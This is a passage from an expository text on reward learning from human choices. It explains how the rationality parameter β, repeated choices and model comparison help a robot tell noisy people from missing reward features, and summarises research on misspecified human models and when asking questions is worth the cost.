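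Comparisons alone can't determine the scale of the means and standard deviations. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that doubling all of them leaves every choice probability unchanged. The same ambiguity exists between β and the weights. It doesn't affect r², where the factor cancels, but it makes the size of any one σ meaningless. Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two extra labels per response, one for whether it meets a low standard of quality and one for whether it meets a high standard.

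A more serious limit is that anonymous choices between two options can't show why people disagree, as Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*. A 50–50 split could come from people who choose at random, from two camps with firm and opposite views, or from people who have no preference but must pick something. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotations reflect no underlying preference.

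Saravanan and colleagues show that asking the same person the same question twice separates lasting differences between people from momentary noise. When annotators split 50–50 on a comparison, two different annotators disagree half the time. If an annotator also contradicts herself half the time, the split is all noise, and if she never does, it comes entirely from lasting differences. Letting people answer "no preference" reveals how many are indifferent. So far the evidence is mathematical proof and synthetic data. The proof assumes that the second answer is independent of the first once the person's views are fixed. A real annotator may remember her first answer and repeat it, which would make her preferences look firmer than they are.

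## Telling a noisy person from a missing feature

Repeated choices can help the robot with the cup tell a noisy person from a missing feature, much as repeated questions help with annotators. In the three-route example, a person chose route C three times to keep the cup away from her body. The robot couldn't represent that wish, and it assigned a 96% probability to β = 0.1, the lowest value on its list.

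Now suppose that a careless person wants a short path but chooses A, then C, then B. "Short path" gives A a cost of 0 and the other two routes a cost of 2. The probability of her three choices is therefore

0.3792 × 0.3104 × 0.3104 = 0.0365 at β = 0.1

0.7870 × 0.1065 × 0.1065 = 0.0089 at β = 1

and practically zero at β = 10. "Avoid laptop", under which only B costs 0, gives the same figures. The probability of β = 0.1 is then 0.0365 / (0.0365 + 0.0089), or 80%. Any threshold between 0.1 and 1 raises the flag for both people, although the robot lacks a feature for only one of them.

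### What repeated choices add

Suppose the designers add a third hypothesis, "keep away from the body", under which A and B cost 2 and C costs 0. To compare the hypotheses, the robot averages the probability of the three choices over the three values of β. The last row is for someone who picks routes completely at random:

| Hypothesis | C, C, C | A, C, B |
|---|---|---|
| "Short path" | 0.0104 | 0.0152 |
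| "Avoid laptop" | 0.0104 | 0.0152 |
| "Keep away from the body" | 0.5140 | 0.0152 |
| Random choice | 0.0370 | 0.0370 |

The new hypothesis explains C, C, C about 50 times better than "short path" does, but it explains A, C, B no better. So β measures the size of the misfit, while the pattern over repeated input helps show its cause. Scattered choices suggest noise, while choices that consistently depart from the model suggest the model lacks something.

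The factor of 50 overstates the evidence because it comes from a comparison with "short path", which makes C unlikely. Three Cs in a row are only 14 times as likely under the new hypothesis as under random choice. If one episode in ten involves a missing feature and the rest involve random choosers, the odds after three Cs are about 1.5 to 1 in favor of a missing feature.

The designers also happened to add exactly the right hypothesis. A robot that doesn't know which feature is missing can still test whether the person has a favourite route, by averaging over the three possible favourites. This vaguer hypothesis makes three choices of C about 5 times as likely as random choice does, and five choices of C about 36 times as likely. The robot can therefore detect a consistent preference before anyone has named the feature, but it needs more repetitions than it would with the right hypothesis.

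### Where the cause matters

How much the robot needs to know about the cause depends on what it does next:

| Case | Response to a poor fit | Cost if the person was only noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Orders | Obeys every order from then on | The robot no longer corrects her mistakes |
| Drones and cars | Guards against more of her possible movements | A longer or slower trip |
| Pushes | Learns little from the push | She has to push again |
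| Shared control | Returns control, and may ask for demonstrations | She loses help she may badly need |
| Feature traces | Stops and asks for about ten traces | She teaches a feature the robot already has |

A drone can reasonably keep a greater distance whether a pedestrian is wandering or heading for an unlisted goal. A robot that learns a reward has a harder decision because the right response depends on the cause. If the person is noisy, the robot should collect more input to average out her mistakes. If a feature is missing, more input of the same kind won't supply it, so the robot needs to add a feature or ask a question.

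### Four explanations for a low β

Another possible explanation, besides noise and missing features, is that the Boltzmann model describes how people choose inaccurately, as Bobu and colleagues acknowledged in their work on pushes.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give an example from Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The ten people who played it generally failed to allow for gravity, so when the pad was off to one side, they tended to crash before reaching it. The learner could represent their goal, the position of the pad. But their errors had a common direction, so a learner that treated them as random could conclude that the players were aiming for a nearer spot.

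A person can also act sensibly on a false belief about how the world works. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested the effect of such beliefs in a randomised trial with 211 people. Participants helped a cartoon elf plan a route to a cookie across a grid with holes. The researchers told some participants that the ground was stable, and others that it was slippery, so the elf might slide into a hole if she walked along an edge. Everyone had the same goal, and nobody saw the elf walk, so participants could not check what they had been told about the ground.

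Participants then rated the risk of slipping and gave three kinds of feedback. They chose between two plans, dragged points on a plan to correct it, and placed obstacles that made the elf stop and plan again. The researchers scored this feedback by how closely the resulting paths matched good routes for slippery ground and for stable ground.

Telling participants that the ground was safe lowered the risk they perceived by 1.33 standard deviations when the ground looked grassy and by 0.92 when it looked icy. It also shifted their feedback towards routes that suit stable ground, by about one standard deviation in both settings. The researchers attribute 0.59 and 0.33 standard deviations of this shift to the change in perceived risk. They found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback, so a designer can't expect to avoid the problem by replacing comparisons with corrections.

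The division into parts is less certain than the total, because the researchers randomized the instructions but not the beliefs. Some participants may also have taken the instruction as a hint about which answer to give, though the researchers tried to discourage this by wording it as a description of the ground. The trial shows that beliefs change feedback, but it didn't include a reward learner, so it doesn't show how far a robot's estimates would go wrong.

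Suppose a person takes a long detour around some holes because she wrongly believes the ground near them is unsafe, and a robot that knows the ground is safe watches her. If the robot has no feature for distance from the edge, β, its confidence in its model of her, falls. If it has that feature, β stays high and the robot concludes that she likes to keep away from edges. The same false belief can therefore trigger an alarm in one robot and go undetected in another.

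Shaheen and colleagues doubt that experience will always correct such beliefs. A cautious person may never let the robot take the step that would prove her wrong. They point to earlier methods, including one by Gong and Zhang, that infer a person's beliefs and reward together. A simpler check would be to tell her that the ground is safe. If she accepts the correction, a detour caused by the belief should disappear, while one caused by a preference should remain.

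### When β stays high by mistake

A known feature can stand in for a missing one, as when people steered the cup around themselves and the laptop at the same time. *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning* found similar errors in rewards learned from comparisons, on tasks such as feeding a person and scratching an itch.

A rich hypothesis space can also hide a missing feature, as with the networks that learn without a feature list. Bobu and colleagues warn that the missing feature may then look like slight noise. Suppose the robot can assign any cost to each of the three routes, and over 100 trips the person takes A 50 times, B 30 times and C 20 times. With β at 1, costs of 0, 0.51 and 0.92 reproduce these frequencies. Even if the designer fixes the scale of the costs, β shows only how varied the person's choices are. It can't reveal a missing feature, because the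 robot could have fitted any other frequencies just as well.

Skalse and Abate (2022) note in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the same is true of whole tasks. If a person takes every possible action with nonzero probability, there is a reward under which her behaviour follows the Boltzmann model exactly.

### Why behaviour can't separate values from irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the difficulty goes deeper than the choice of features. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is whatever process turns her reward into behaviour, including all her biases. The robot sees only the behaviour, and must work out both. For someone who takes route C every time, at least three pairs fit perfectly:

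| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Route C | She picks what she likes best |
| Any route except C | She picks what she likes least |
| Nothing in particular | She takes C whatever her reward is |

More observation doesn't help, because each pair of planner and reward can be extended to every situation in which the robot might watch the person. Any reward fits any behaviour if the planner ignores the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that if the robot makes no assumptions about the planner, it can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one, whatever it does.

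Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and find that choosing the simplest doesn't single out the right one here. Absurd pairs like those in the table are among the simplest, since they need little more than a description of the behaviour. A realistic pair is also about as simple as one in which the person has the opposite reward and always pursues the opposite of what she wants.

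Realistic accounts of people are probably longer than the absurd ones. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to specify many such details. The claim that realistic accounts are longer is a conjecture with informal support. The whole result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any chosen explanation short.

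If the Boltzmann model allowed β to be negative, a person with β = −10 and all her costs reversed would make exactly the same choices as one with β = 10 and the original costs. Observed choices can't distinguish the two, so designers exclude the mirror image by requiring β to be at least 0, which assumes that people tend to choose what they like. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions, and argue that people must share some of them because they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

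Despite this result, a robot can still detect that none of its features explains why a person repeatedly chooses C under the Boltzmann model. But it can't tell from the choices alone whether the person wants C, takes it out of habit, or believes something false about A and B. To decide, it needs an assumption about people or another kind of evidence.

### A perfect fit to the wrong reward

Skalse and Abate study learners whose hypothesis space includes the true reward but whose model of how the person acts on it is wrong. They assume unlimited data and a learner that finds a reward that reproduces the person's behaviour exactly. Any error in the reward therefore occurs despite a perfect fit, so β does not reveal it.

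Their 2022 paper shows that a wrong β by itself only rescales the learned reward and leaves the ranking of behaviours correct, as with the order-following robot that used maximum likelihood. If the learner only needs to find the best behaviour, the person doesn't have to follow the Boltzmann formula at all, as long as she takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best one most often. So random mistakes do little harm in the long run, but a habit that makes a worse action the most common one can mislead the learner permanently.

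An error in the discount rate, which is how quickly a reward loses value with delay, does more damage. Suppose a person values a snack now at 1 and a better snack later at 1.5, and she halves the value of anything that comes later. The snack now is worth 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.25 more to her, so with β at 1 she chooses it 56% of the time. A robot that assumes she keeps 90% of the later value can explain this equally well by inferring that she values the later snack at 0.83, since 1 − 0.9 × 0.83 is also about 0.25. It then wrongly concludes that she likes the later snack less than the one available now, even apart from the delay.

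Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that a nearly correct discount rate doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward, contrary to what they expected in 2022. They measure the error on a scale from 0, when two rewards rank all ways of behaving in the same order, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. However small the mistake in the discount rate, the learner can't guarantee an error below 0.5. The same holds for a mistake about how actions change the world. A robot makes this kind of mistake when it assumes that a person knows the ground is safe and she doesn't.

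They also prove that small changes in behaviour can correspond to large changes in the reward. Suppose one person prefers A to B by 0.001 units, and another prefers B to A by the same amount. With β at 1, the two behave almost identically, as the first chooses A 50.025% of the time and the second 49.975%.

This example also suggests why the theorem's result is often less serious than it sounds. Neither person would lose much if the robot mistook one for the other, but the scale measures only the direction of a preference, not its strength. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their measure is strict and that a different one might allow weaker guarantees.

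A smaller hypothesis space might also help by excluding the rewards that cause the trouble. For example, if the robot knows that only one event is worth anything to the person, the discount rate no longer affects which behaviour is best. But a smaller space, such as one with few features, is more likely to leave out what she wants. Designers have to weigh that against the risk that a robot with many features will explain her behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about her goal.

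### How much small errors matter

Hong and colleagues are more optimistic, although they too start with a negative result. They measure the error in the robot's model of a person as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's true choice probabilities and the ones the robot assumes. They show that in tasks with continuous actions, this divergence can be arbitrarily small in every situation while the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half its maximum.

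For their proof, Hong and colleagues construct an adversarial case where the person departs from the model only at the actions in the data. In their toy example, people with an extreme preference are a billion times more drawn to a tiny range of actions around the one the robot happened to see. They consider such a case unlikely in practice.

They then prove that the error stays under control if two assumptions hold. One is that a single reward fits the data best. The other, called strong log-concavity, roughly means that the logarithm of each choice's probability curves downwards as the reward changes. For instance, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, a higher reward for chocolate can't make her switch to vanilla. Under these assumptions,

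average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence

where c measures how strongly the curve bends. With c at 0.5 and a divergence of 0.01, the error is at most 0.04, and halving the divergence halves the bound.

The experiments support this. Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, misunderstood how their actions worked or were still learning the task, and small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward. In the test with real players, the inferred reward improved as they shifted the assumed model in steps from nearly perfect play towards imitating the ten people. But each test had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, and the learner could always represent the right answer. The tests therefore support using better models of human error, but they don't show what happens when a feature is missing.

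Skalse and Abate object to the assumptions behind the bound because several rewards fit equally well in most real problems, and it is unclear how often strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation problem where strong log-concavity fails. Distance between parameters can also be a misleading measure, since weights of 0.01 and −0.01 are very close but represent opposite preferences.

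Both papers imply that a good fit is weak evidence that the reward is right. Small differences between the true and assumed models are also slow to detect. If each choice adds an average of only 0.01 to the natural logarithm of the odds favoring the true model over the assumed one, reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 300 choices. A robot is unlikely to notice such an error after watching a person for an afternoon.

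### What the remedies require

Varied input exposes a wrong hypothesis faster when that hypothesis agrees less often with the right one. Suppose avoiding the laptop and avoiding the person call for the same path in 70% of kitchen arrangements. If the arrangements are independent, the wrong explanation has a 17% chance of fitting all of the first five and a 3% chance of fitting all of the first ten. Bobu and colleagues say researchers still need to work out how a robot should ask for diverse input and show the person what it has learned.

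Varying the arrangement helps less when the person has a false belief, because she will hold that belief in every arrangement. It also works best if the robot's hypothesis space stays fixed during the test. Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot that keeps revising its hypothesis space to fit new data may overfit to the most recent data.

Calibration measures how noisy people are when the robot's model isn't missing a feature. It requires input for which the robot already knows the goal, as in the study with labelled pushes. That study pooled its participants, but a separate estimate for each person would be better here. A sequence like A, C, B is no reason to suspect the model if the person's β is 0.1 on a task with a known goal, but it may point to a missing feature if her β is usually 10. The estimate has to come from the same interface and a similar task, and it can go out of date if her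 tremor varies or she gets better with practice.

Model comparison separated C, C, C from A, C, B. It needs a candidate feature, or at least a vague alternative such as "she has some favourite route". It also has to penalise flexible hypotheses, since a model with more freedom can always fit at least as well. Averaging over the possible favourites does this. For A, C, B, the average probability is 0.0152, lower than the 0.0370 for random choice, so the robot has no reason to attribute a preference to the careless person.

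The comparison also needs enough repetitions, and a noisier person requires many more. Suppose the robot must distinguish a person who prefers route A from one who prefers route C. With β at 1, each takes her favourite route 79% of the time, and the robot needs about two choices on average to tell them apart at odds of 20 to 1. With β at 0.1, each takes her favourite only 38% of the time, and the robot needs about 220. The pattern of choices is therefore least informative for a shaky operator, whom a robot might wrongly suspect of doing something new, so asking her may be the only practical option.

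### When an alarm justifies a question

Whether to ask depends on how often alarms are right and on what each kind of mistake costs. The robot-arm experiments don't report a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for the same threshold, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose that a feature is missing in 10% of episodes, and that the alarm sounds in 80% of those episodes and 20% of the others. In 1,000 episodes this gives:

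| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature missing | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Nothing missing | 180 | 720 | 900 |

Only 80 of the 260 alarms (31%) are right. If the robot asks a question after every alarm, it asks 180 needless questions and prevents 80 misses. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if a miss does more than 180 / 80 = 2.25 times as much harm as a needless question. (The harm of a miss here is net of the harm of asking.) Asking in every episode, rather than only after alarms, is worthwhile only if this ratio exceeds 720 / 20 = 36, because the extra 720 questions would prevent only 20 more misses.

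The designer can also make the alarm less sensitive. Suppose a stricter threshold catches 50% of the missing features and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other episodes. These are the total costs over 1,000 episodes, with a needless question counted as 1:

| Cost of a miss | Never ask | Strict threshold | Original threshold | Always ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 145 | 220 | 900 |
| 5 | 500 | 295 | 280 | 900 |
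| 10 | 1,000 | 545 | 380 | 900 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 2,545 | 1,180 | 900 |

No single threshold is best in every case. A robot carrying an empty cup can miss some features without much harm, while one carrying boiling water over someone's lap should ask much more readily. The best threshold also depends on the type of question, since picking one of two paths takes less effort than giving ten feature traces.

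Waiting for a second alarm from the same person may help, depending on what causes the false alarms. With the original threshold, if all alarms are independent, two in a row occur in 64 of the 100 cases with a missing feature and 36 of the 900 without one, so two alarms correctly indicate a missing feature 64% of the time. But if all the false alarms come from the same fifth of users, whose hands shake every day, all 180 recur and two alarms are right only 26% of the time. For those users, the robot should calibrate on a task with a known goal before it asks them to teach it anything.
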